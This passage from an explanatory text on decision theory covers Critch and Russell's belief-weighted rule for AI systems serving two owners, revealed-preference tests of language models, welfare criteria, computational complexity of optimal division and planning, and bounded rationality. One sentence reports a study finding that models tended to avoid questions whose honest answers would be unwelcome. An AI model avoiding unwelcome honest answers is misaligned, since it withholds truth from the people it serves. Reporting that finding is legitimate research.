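In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each has a utility of 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

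A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities cannot follow that policy, because the cake's colour doesn't affect which option has the highest sum. The robot gives Alice every cake if her weight is above two-thirds, gives Bob every cake if her weight is below one-third, and splits the cake in between. When two options tie, the robot could choose between them by colour, but that doesn't give both owners 27 either.

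Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the machine always chooses the action with the highest value of

w₁ × P₁(o) × EU₁ + w₂ × P₂(o) × EU₂.

Here P₁(o) is the probability owner 1 originally assigned to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's actions. EU₁ is the action's expected utility to owner 1 under that owner's updated beliefs. The terms for owner 2 are defined the same way. With starting weights of one half, if the cake is red, handing it to Alice scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10 and handing it to Bob scores 1.5.

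The weight therefore shifts towards the owner whose beliefs predicted the observations better. Suppose the machine makes ten independent yes-or-no observations, and Alice gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 each time while Bob gives it 0.4. If seven of the ten are "yes", weights that started equal end up at about five to one in Alice's favour. When the owners have the same beliefs, the weights stay the same and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

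The proof starts from the separating-line argument, which shows that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities. The same policy would be best for a single agent who thought that a hidden coin toss, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, had decided whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utilities were the true ones. That agent would update the two probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence came in, and the machine's weights change in the same way. The change in weights only settles the bet implied by the owners' different beliefs, and is not evidence about who deserves the cake.

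*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the result, criticises existing algorithms for learning with several objectives because they make no allowance for differences of belief. The practical motive is to make shared machines attractive. Critch and Russell suggest that two nations unable to agree on a policy for a joint AI system might race to build separate ones, with less time to make either safe. A policy that each side expects to work in its favour could persuade them to share a system.

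This requires the owners to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch and Russell call a critical assumption. If their disagreement came from private evidence, as in the urn example, they might do better to share the evidence than to bet on it. The owners must also keep to the agreement afterwards, even though Bob has every reason to demand half once the cake turns out to be red.

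The cake policy is also a clear case of spurious unanimity. If Alice and Bob shared a probability p that the cake is red, Alice would prefer the bet to an equal split only if p were above two-thirds, and Bob only if it were below one-third. The bet always produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40. An assessor who used the owners' own beliefs would therefore fault the robot for splitting the cake, and one who used any single belief that left the colour uncertain would fault it for carrying out the bet.

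## Can an agent's choices show that it maximises utility?

The examples so far included each agent's utilities, but an assessor of a real agent usually knows only what it chose and what else it could have chosen. Economists infer preferences from choices using a method called revealed preference, which began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. The method can test whether any utility function fits an agent's choices.

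### Contradictory purchases

If an agent buys bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y, economists say that x is directly revealed preferred to y. If the agent also bought y when it could have afforded z, then x is revealed preferred to z through a chain of comparisons. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then x did not cost strictly less than y when the agent bought y. Otherwise the agent could have bought x and had money left over, but it bought y even though its other purchases imply that y is no better than x.

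Suppose an agent buys two goods on two occasions, and the prices change in between.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

Each time the agent bought one bundle, it could have bought the other for 1 less. The first purchase implies that (1,2) is better than (2,1), and the second implies the reverse, so the agent violates GARP. It also wasted money, because it paid 10 for the two bundles and would have paid 8 if it had bought each on the other occasion.

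According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), if an agent's choices between two bundles directly contradict each other, the agent cannot have been maximising any complete preference, meaning one that compares every pair of options. If contradictions appear only in longer chains of choices, a complete preference may still fit, but it can't be transitive. The test assumes that tastes stay the same between purchases, so an agent that had changed its mind would also fail.

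### Afriat's theorem and his index

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all that utility maximisation requires of a finite set of purchases. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem as an equivalence: the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the goods, that each purchase maximises within its budget. Finding such a function comes down to finding a utility number u_t for each bundle x_t and a positive number λ_t for each occasion, such that

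u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for all s and t.

Here p_t is the list of prices on occasion t, and λ_t is the value of an extra unit of money. In words, switching to another bundle cannot add more utility than the extra spending is worth. In the example, the two inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

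GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so Afriat also devised a score, now called the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, an assessor counts a comparison only if the rejected bundle cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, then finds the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 4/5 of the agent's spending both times. The contradiction remains for any e above 0.8, but at 0.8 the two comparisons become ties, so the index is 0.8. The usual reading is that the agent wasted up to 20 per cent of its budget.

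The index can understate an agent's inconsistency, because removing the weakest comparison is enough to break a cycle. If (2,1) had cost 4.95 instead of 4 on the first occasion, the index would have been 0.99, however bad the second purchase was. Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle cost as much as the chosen one. He also proves that drawing prices at random avoids this. Money pump indices, which measure how much a trader could extract from the agent's inconsistency, do not have this fault, but they can jump when the agent's choices change only slightly.

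### What a pass shows

An agent that passes GARP has chosen as if it were maximising some utility function. The theorem doesn't identify which one, and usually many fit. A program passes if it always spends its whole budget on the first good, since its choices maximise the quantity of that good. A program that always splits its budget equally between two goods also passes, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. Neither program has to compare bundles. Passing also doesn't show that an agent's goals are good, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible ones.

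Satisfying GARP also does not show that an agent maximises expected utility. Suppose an agent can buy any quantity of tickets that pay £1 if it rains, and of tickets that pay £1 if it is sunny. When both kinds cost one token, it buys 3 rain tickets and 2 sun tickets. Later, when it has more tokens and the price of a sun ticket has doubled, it buys 10 rain tickets and 11 sun tickets. These choices satisfy GARP because the agent could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But if an extra pound is never worth more to the agent when it is richer, no single probability of rain fits both purchases, because the first implies that rain is at least as likely as sun and the second implies that sun is at least twice as likely as rain.

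In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a stricter test that catches such cases. An agent's purchases pass if and only if one set of probabilities and one concave utility function can explain them all. Andrews found no study that had applied a test of this kind to language models. An agent that passed might still have false beliefs, like the walker who carries an umbrella through the desert.

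Finally, the test may be too easy. In the two-purchase example, suppose the agent picks a random point on each budget line. The two choices contradict each other only if each falls within the third of its line that the other budget covers, which has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A random chooser would therefore pass eight times out of nine. As *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) recounts, Becker had the idea of using random consumers as a benchmark in 1962, and Bronars examined how often they fail such tests in 1987. If random choosers usually pass, a pass is weak evidence that an agent maximises utility. Like the random traders in Gode and Sunder's markets, random choosers provide a baseline that an agent has to beat.

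### GPT's purchases

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on a language model. It tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of 25 tasks, the model had to divide 100 points between two goods at randomly generated prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran the 25 tasks 100 times for each pair of goods and gave the same tasks to a representative US sample.

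Between 81 and 95 of every 100 runs contained no violation of GARP, and GPT's average index was higher than people's in all four areas. The test was demanding, because 99.9 per cent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But the scores fell when Chen and colleagues changed the format. In one variation, they stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged. In another, they offered 11 points on the budget line instead of the whole line.

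| Choices about | People | GPT | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's consistency also fell in the new formats, but by less than GPT's. In the sharing tasks, just rewording the prices lowered GPT's average score from 0.997 to 0.698, and GPT then tended to take slightly more of a good when its relative price rose.

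GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and researchers have since run similar tests on other models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four of them with people on choices about risk and sharing. GPT and DeepSeek were more consistent than people on both kinds of choice. Qwen was more consistent than people on sharing, but Llama was less consistent than people on risk.

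### Choosing between pairs

Most recent studies ask a model to choose between two options at a time, rather than spend a budget. They then look for cycles, in which the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models had fewer cycles and that a utility function predicted their choices more accurately. These choices were stated preferences, since the models only picked between descriptions of outcomes.

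In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks the models chose. The more capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Among other preferences, models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Several models also strongly favoured options in certain positions in the prompt, so Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated this bias separately. How coherent the preferences are remains in dispute. Andrews reports that the stress tests in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found substantial incoherence.

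Testers must also decide what counts as a ranking, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders. In 36 of the 60 sets of choices, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's majority choices. In only eight did the model follow the ranking at least nine times in ten. No model's choices fitted a single ranking in all 12 sets.

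Wording and training both affect the results. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models and found substantial evidence of intransitivity only in the chat and instruct versions, most often when the question gave probabilities as percentages. Such failures were few, so the pattern is tentative. Reasoning before answering seems to help. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that chose almost completely rationally when they reasoned step by step, but otherwise chose noisily and sometimes ignored probabilities.

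### Training text and prompts

A sceptic can reply that a model's consistency comes from its training text and not from preferences. Many published experiments state prices in the format that suited GPT-3.5, so the model may have learned how people answer such questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that training text may also explain the failures, because phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing money and the model may fall back on them when the format is unfamiliar. This can explain why its choices responded so little to prices. It doesn't fully explain the lower scores, since a program that always split its points equally would pass GARP perfectly, so the model must have applied the habit inconsistently.

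The prompt is another possible source. Chen and colleagues told GPT to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. Varying the described person's age, sex, education or ethnicity did not affect the scores, but Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving models expert roles, such as "economist", made them much less consistent.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives do not easily explain many of the preferences they found, because developers often reward models for tedious work that the models still avoid. But these preferences could still come from the training text, which records what people like and dislike.

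Afriat's theorem applies regardless of why an agent's choices are consistent, but the reason matters when an assessor wants to predict choices outside the test. If a model is consistent only in a familiar format, the utility function that fits its answers is a poor guide to its choices in other formats. Andrews therefore recommends putting the same problem to a model in several wordings and counting contradictions between the answers as violations. Even stable preferences may have little effect on other behaviour. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' work by using the models' preferences as incentives, which had no reliable effect.

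### When preferences contradict each other

The Pareto criterion relies on each party's preferences, so if one party's preferences are inconsistent, its verdicts can be too. In the earlier example, A holds item Y, B holds item X, and a swap would take them from (4,3) to (8,9). Suppose instead that A picks whichever item the question names first. The swap then counts as a Pareto improvement if the question names X first, and as a harm to A if it names Y first. Mongin makes a separate point, that even a settled preference, such as a smoker's, may not serve a person's welfare.

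In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed a repair that uses only choices. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", such as the order of presentation or the default, which may affect the choice but which the assessor considers irrelevant. They rank x above y only if x is "unambiguously chosen" over y, meaning that the agent never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

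This ranking cannot contain a cycle. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z and z above x, and the agent had to choose among all three. Whichever option the agent chose, one ranked above it would also have been available, which contradicts the definition of the ranking. This proof relies on Bernheim and Rangel's assumption that the agent chooses something from every finite set of options.

But the ranking can have gaps. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from {a, b, c}. Then a ranks above b and b ranks above c, but a and c are unranked because the agent has chosen each when the other was available.

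Suppose the agent maximises some utility function under each condition and can face every set of options under every condition. The repair then amounts to applying the Pareto criterion within one agent, with each condition treated as a separate person. It ranks x above y when the agent strictly prefers x to y under every condition.

### The generalised Pareto optimum

For several parties, Bernheim and Rangel call an outcome a weak generalised Pareto optimum if there is no feasible alternative that every party unambiguously chooses over it. At least one such outcome always exists. They also extend the first welfare theorem to consumers with almost any pattern of behaviour, provided that firms maximise profit and all choices count. The budget argument still works because, if everyone unambiguously chooses y over x, nobody could have afforded their share of y when they chose x, so y must cost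 more than all their budgets together.

Because the criterion is so general, it may rule out very little. The more erratic an agent's choices are, the more easily an outcome counts as "optimal". When A picks whichever item the question names first, A does not unambiguously choose X over Y, so the swap no longer counts as an improvement. The allocation (4,3), the only one of the four that failed the original test, now passes, and every way of handing out the two items is a generalised optimum.

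Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the ranking becomes extremely coarse when choices conflict severely. They show that it approaches the standard ranking as the conflicts shrink, and they allow an assessor to disregard some choices, such as those made when the agent was confused. But the assessor then has to justify these exclusions, and may not be able to do so from the choices alone.

Random variation is a particular difficulty for language models. Suppose a model prefers x to y but picks y by chance 1 per cent of the time. Over 500 independent trials, the probability that it picks y at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. A single such choice leaves x and y unranked. Ranking x above y whenever the model chooses x most of the time would allow cycles again. For example, if the model draws one of the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy at random for each choice, it picks x over y, y over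 z and z over x two-thirds of the time each.

Wang and colleagues deal with noise by estimating a score for each option and correcting for its position in the prompt. This ranks far more options, but it assumes that stable preferences lie behind the varying answers, and Bernheim and Rangel designed their criterion to avoid that assumption.

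## How much computation do the criteria demand?

Afriat's test assumes that an agent compared the bundle it chose with every other bundle it could afford. An agent that knows its preferences, its budget and the prices may still not have time to compare thousands of bundles. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to this kind of assumption throughout economics. He described the "economic man" of traditional theory as someone with extensive knowledge of his circumstances, stable preferences and enough skill in computation to find the best action available to him. Simon thought this model needed "fairly drastic revision", because he saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do such calculations, or even could.

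### Satisficing

Simon later called his alternative satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it would regard as satisfactory, then looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

One of Simon's examples is a house seller who would be satisfied with $15,000. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to answer today's buyer before hearing from tomorrow's. Simon showed that the best policy is to accept an offer only if it exceeds what the seller can expect from waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller has to take the last one. The third day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the right minimum for the second day. By the same reasoning,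 the right minimum for the first day is $16,250.

| Minimum on day 1 | Minimum on day 2 | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|
| $16,250 (best) | $15,000 (best) | $16,953 |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $16,875 |
| $19,000 | $19,000 | $15,855 |

A sensible aspiration level costs this seller only $78, while an unrealistic one costs over $1,000. To calculate the best minimums, the seller needs to know how likely each offer is on every remaining day. A satisficer can start with a high aspiration level and lower it as offers arrive.

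Searching for a good enough option can take far less computation than searching for the best one. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He tried two positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position instead of the best move, and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

A satisficer, which accepts the first option it finds good enough, can choose a dominated option. A seller with two written offers in sealed envelopes may open the one for $16,000 first and accept it without seeing the other, which is for $25,000. The case against dominated actions applies only to agents that know of the better alternative. This seller didn't know of it, but could have found out by opening the second envelope.

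### Unknown facts and unknown consequences

The seller may not know how likely each offer is, because that depends on facts about the housing market that the seller can learn only by gathering evidence. The seller may also not know the best minimum price, even though it follows from those facts by arithmetic alone. Expected utility theory allows for the first kind of ignorance but not the second.

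Suppose a stranger has written a digit on a card and offers a prize for guessing it. The theory allows an agent with no clues to give each digit a probability of one tenth. If the prize is instead for naming some remote digit of π, the theory forbids those probabilities, however sensible they seem. The digit follows from the definition of π, and the laws of probability require an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls this assumption logical omniscience. The π example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote one of the theory's standard sets of axioms. He pointed out that a person could comply with them only by computing the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. He suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking within the theory would lead to paradox, but he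 could not prove it.

The statistician I. J. Good suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the digit and withholds some of the information. An agent can consistently be unsure what the accomplice knows, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this changes what the agent is uncertain about. Other writers keep omniscience as the ideal and measure how far an agent's probabilities fall short of it. Theories of bounded optimality instead use a standard that accounts for the time and computation that deliberation takes.

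The distinction matters for the two purchasing programs that belong to one company and share all their information. They still have to work out which deal is best, so the first-best may not be the right benchmark for them after all.

### Finding an optimal division and checking one

Suppose A and B have to divide 30 items and know each other's values. Each item can go to either of them, so there are 2³⁰ divisions, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that examines a billion divisions per second can check them all in about one second. With 100 items there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ divisions, and the same computer needs 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle ten more items in the same time.

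Many problems don't require such a search. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. They call the class of such yes-or-no problems P. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) defends the line between polynomial and exponential growth as a useful middle ground, because the difference between n and 2n steps depends too much on the technology and a line between finite and infinite would leave out differences that people care about.

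If values are additive, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its items, A and B can find a Pareto-optimal division quickly. They give each item to whoever values it more, which takes 100 comparisons for 100 items. This division has the highest possible total value, and a Pareto improvement would raise the total, so none exists. But if A and B already hold some items, this division may leave one of them worse off, and that agent will refuse it. They then need to find out whether any other division is a Pareto improvement on the one they have, which is much harder.

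A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a jigsaw can be completed, since the finished puzzle is the proof. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a proof. Whether a division is Pareto optimal is in coNP, since one better division proves a "no". Confirming a "yes" means showing that no other division is better, and no known type of proof for this is always short.

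De Keijzer (2008), in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems*, proved that deciding whether an allocation of indivisible goods is Pareto optimal is coNP-complete when agents have additive values. A polynomial-time method for this problem would yield one for every problem in coNP, and therefore in NP. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that none does.

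De Keijzer's proof uses many agents. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Bu and Tao (2026) prove in a few lines that two are enough. They restate subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target, as a division of items between two agents. For example, the list might be 3, 8, 15, 17 and 29, with a target of 40. Agent A holds five items that both agents value at these numbers, and agent B holds two other items, P and Q.

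| | A's five items | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3, 8, 15, 17, 29 | 40.5 | 31.5 |
| Value to B | 3, 8, 15, 17, 29 | 40 | 32 |

The total can rise only if P goes to A and Q stays with B. B wants at least 40 in return for P, and A will give up no more than 40.5, so A has to find items worth exactly 40. The items worth 3, 8 and 29 add up to 40, so the division is not Pareto optimal. If the target is 41 instead, P is worth 41.5 to A and 41 to B, and Q is worth 30.5 to A and 31 to B. None of the 32 possible selections from A's items adds up to 41, so the division is Pareto optimal. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether a division is Pareto optimal could therefore also solve every subset-sum puzzle quickly.

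This example depends on the items being indivisible. If A and B could split items, and every value were positive, they would only have to calculate the ratio of A's value to B's for each item. The division would be Pareto optimal exactly when every item A held any part of had a ratio at least as high as every item B held any part of. Splitting restores the convexity that the separating-line argument requires.

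Hard cases also require either large values or many agents. Bu and Tao show that the problem is in P for a fixed number of agents whose values are whole numbers in a fixed range. For example, if two agents each assign every one of 100 items a whole number from 0 to 10, neither agent's total can exceed 1,000, so a program can go through the items one by one and record which of about a million pairs of totals are attainable. With no limit on the number of agents, the problem is coNP-complete even if every value is 0, 1 or 2.

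### Items that are worth more together

A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a telecoms company may want a radio licence only if it also gets the licence for the neighbouring region. If values depend on combinations like this, an agent needs a value for every bundle. With 30 items there are 2³⁰ − 1 non-empty bundles.

In *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, Nisan and Segal (2006) asked how much two agents must tell each other about their values to be sure of finding the division of items with the highest total value. In the worst case, the agents must exchange at least as many numbers as it takes to describe one agent's values in full. Nisan and Segal assume that both agents are honest, so this requirement adds to the incentive problems that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied.

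An example with two items shows why. A values X at 3, Y at 5 and the pair at 10, while B values X at 5, Y at 7 and the pair at 10, so all four divisions total 10. If A valued X at 4 instead, the best division would give X to A and Y to B, for a total of 11. If A valued Y at 6, it would give Y to A and X to B. If A valued the pair at 11, it would give both to A. The agents therefore can't be sure which division is best until they have established A's value for every bundle. Nisan and Segal show that, whatever values A has, one can construct values for B that make every division tie in this way.

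Approximate answers can require just as much communication as exact ones. With two agents, selling all the items as one lot to the agent who values the lot more guarantees at least half of the highest possible total, because neither agent's share of the best division can be worth more to it than the whole lot. To guarantee more than half, the agents must exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items, which is about 155 million bits for 30 items.

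Nisan and Segal wrote that communicating a billion numbers was beyond any human or machine. At four bytes each, the numbers would fill about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can now send in minutes. The minimum for dividing 30 items, 155 million bits, is only 19 megabytes. The amount of communication required therefore doesn't excuse two programs that fail to divide 30 items well, if each already has its own value for every bundle. For 100 items, however, the minimum is about 10²⁹ bits, more than any foreseeable machine could send.

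The bound applies to finding the allocation with the highest total utility. If the agents can't pay each other and losing any item would make A worse off, giving everything to A is Pareto optimal and requires no communication.

Some kinds of values also make the task much easier. If a rise in one item's price never reduces demand for the others, one price per item is enough, as in Hayek's account of tin. If each extra item is worth less the more an agent already has, the agents can hand out the items in a fixed order, giving each to whoever would gain more from it at that point. This guarantees at least half of the highest possible total value, and two agents dividing 100 items need to report only 200 numbers.

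### Equilibria

The benchmark of 9/64 for a buyer and a seller assumes that they reach an equilibrium. A simple formula describes one in that example, but agents in larger games have to search for one. A Nash equilibrium always exists in a game with finitely many players and options if the players may randomise, so the only difficulty is finding it.

PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into finding the end of a path through a certain kind of building. Every room has at most one way in and one way out, and the doors work in one direction only. If you start in a room with no way in and keep walking, you must reach a room with no way out, because the building is finite and you can never return to a room you have left. But you may have to walk through most of the building first, and the number of rooms can be exponential in the length of the rules that describe the building.

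Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts that Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for four or more players, and that others soon extended the proof to three. Chen and Deng then proved it for two. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the problem stays PPAD-complete even if each player may fall short of the best reply by a small amount that shrinks as the game grows. For a fixed shortfall, a known method takes roughly n^(log n) steps when each player has n options, which is about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 options, with logarithms to base 2. Rubinstein showed that, under a plausible assumption, no method does much better once the permitted shortfall is small enough.

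An agent that already has probabilities for its opponent's choices can calculate the average utility of each of its own options and pick the highest, without finding an equilibrium. It is harder to find beliefs and choices that are consistent with each other for both players.

### Planning with a partial view

Expected utility is also easy to calculate for one action with a few possible results, like taking an umbrella. It is harder when an agent has to plan many steps ahead. If the agent can always see the state it is in, it can work backwards from the last step, as the house seller did. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a running time for this proportional to K⁴ when there are at most K states, K actions and K steps.

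One example of a partial view is deciding when to feed a baby. The parents can't observe hunger directly and have to infer it from the baby's mood and the time since the last feed. The best action may depend on all the actions and observations so far, not just the latest observation. With ten possible actions and ten possible observations at each step, there are 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible histories after 20 steps.

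Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in such problems is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including every problem in NP. If plans can be any length, even deciding whether a good enough plan exists can be undecidable, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains. No program, however fast, can then answer that question correctly in every case, because it might have to search through infinitely many plans.

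### Friedman's "as if" defence

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman defended the assumption that people and firms maximise, even though they don't do the calculations. His example was an expert billiards player, who has learned the right strokes through practice but makes shots as if he knew the equations of motion and could solve them at a glance. Friedman argued that economists should judge an assumption by the predictions it yields, and that firms which stray far from maximising profit tend to go out of business.

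Many economists found this convincing. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and others had excluded the study of how people actually decide from economics, and had accepted it as a fully independent field only if it did not claim to be closely related to economics.

Gode and Sunder's markets support Friedman, because an economist who assumed that the random traders maximised profit would have predicted the markets' efficiency almost perfectly. But Friedman's defence depends on some process, such as practice or competition, that brings behaviour close to the optimum. The complexity results apply to such processes too, since a market that always found the equilibrium of a hard game would itself be a fast method of computing one. The defence also concerns only prediction. The billiards player doesn't calculate his shots, so we can't attribute a miss to a mistake in his equations.

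### Typical cases and near misses

Complexity results usually describe the worst case, which an agent may never meet. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a nearly optimal plan under partial observation unless P equals PSPACE. They added that fast methods will still find good plans in many instances.

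Dobson and colleagues identify one condition that makes planning easier. They call a problem ρ-decodable if the agent can guess the current state from its latest observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is one half, the chance that ten such guesses in a row are all wrong is about one in a thousand. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep a short summary of the possibilities instead of the full history. The planning time for a fixed error then grows much more slowly than exponentially, though it can still be very long. With ten states, ten actions, ten observations, 100 steps, ρ = 1/2 and a permitted error of one step's maximum reward, their formula gives about 10⁴⁶ steps of computation if we set its unspecified constants to 1.

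Nisan and Segal found probability distributions for which agents need an exponential amount of communication, even on average, to do better on average than by selling everything as one lot. A claim that hard cases are rare therefore needs evidence about the cases an agent actually faces. Where hard cases are rare, we can expect an agent to do well most of the time, but a single failure may still have been a hard case.

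A proven approximation guarantee is more reassuring because it covers every case. In the subset-sum example, the existing division has a total of 144 and the best has 144.5, so A and B have 99.7 per cent of the possible value even if they never find the swap. An agent that accepts near-optimal results has little reason to regret missing it. But a guarantee about value does not ensure Pareto optimality, which is pass-or-fail, and this division fails. Some guarantees are also weak. Two agents dividing 100 items may be able to guarantee only half of the highest total, and an assessor who finds them at 60 per cent can't tell from that figure whether they reasoned badly.

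To criticise the agents' reasoning, an assessor has to show that they could have found something better with the time and computing power they had. Simon similarly separated the question of how a limited agent should behave from the question of how to extend its abilities so that it would be more rational "judged from the mountain-top of a more complete model".

Sometimes the assessor can easily show that a search was poor. If two programs hold 50 items each, there are only 2,500 ways to swap one item for another, and a computer can check them all in a moment. If the programs know each other's values and still miss a one-for-one swap that would benefit both, they have searched badly. But there are about 4.5 trillion ways to swap five items for five. Checking them one at a time would take over an hour at a billion per second, so two programs that had a minute and missed a beneficial swap of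 this kind may have searched as well as they could.

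## What is the best an agent with limited resources can do?

Two programs with one minute to find a beneficial swap among trillions need a standard that accounts for the time limit. I. J. Good proposed one in 1971, which he called "type II" rationality. Russell and Subramanian quote his definition: "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality, the ordinary kind, ignores those costs.

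Suppose that t units of thought lead to a decision of quality 1 − e^(−t), and that each unit costs 0.1. The net value of thinking for t units is

1 − e^(−t) − 0.1t.

More thought always improves the decision, but by less and less. The agent should stop when the next bit of thought adds only as much value as the resources it uses are worth, which happens when e^(−t) = 0.1, or t is about 2.3. The decision then has a quality of 0.9 and the thinking has used resources worth 0.23, so the net value is about 0.67. An agent that thinks for 4 units makes a better decision, with a quality of 0.98, but its net value is only 0.58.

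### The regress

To stop at 2.3, the agent has to know the curve and solve an equation, which also takes thought. If that takes half a unit, the net value falls to 0.62, and the agent would have done better to stop at 2 or 3 out of habit, for a net value of about 0.66 or 0.65. But deciding whether the calculation is worthwhile takes thought too, as does deciding whether to think about that, and so on without end.

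*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the problem using the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They can first choose a method for deciding, and before that a method for choosing methods. The same argument seems to justify each further step. Some writers conclude that a theory which takes into account the resources that thinking uses has to give up optimisation altogether.

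Others have tried to show that the sequence ends somewhere. Barton Lipman extended it through infinitely many levels until it settled on a single problem containing all the agent's options, including every way of deliberating. Philippe Mongin proved that, under certain conditions, rational deliberation leads to the same action from every level above some point. Jon Elster suggested that the agent should stop deliberating at some level and accept a satisfactory option. Thorstad replies that choosing what counts as satisfactory can take deliberation too. He also doubts that infinite hierarchies describe anything real people face.

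His own solution is to judge each level separately. An amount of savings is rational if no other amount has higher expected utility, and a method of deciding is rational if no other method has higher expected utility once the resources it uses are counted, so nobody has to solve all the levels together. People can deliberate only at the first few levels, and the best choice at a very high level may be not to deliberate.

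This removes the logical difficulty, although the agent still needs something to make it stop. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, points out that the agent need not calculate when to stop in order to stop at a good time. He defines the value of a program π as

V(π) = U(π) − C(π),

where U(π) is how well the program performs and C(π) is what it costs to run. An outside assessor can use this formula even if the agent has never considered it. In the example, an agent that always stops at 2 units gets more than 99 per cent of the highest possible net value without ever thinking about when to stop.

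### From actions to programs

Russell and Subramanian compared four standards that AI researchers might adopt. Each one evaluates something different.

| Standard | What it evaluates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Each action, as if computing took no time | No real agent can meet it outside trivial environments |
| Calculative rationality | The answer a program eventually gives | The answer may come too late |
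| Metalevel rationality (Good's type II) | Each course of deliberation and the action it leads to | Finding the best deliberation takes time |
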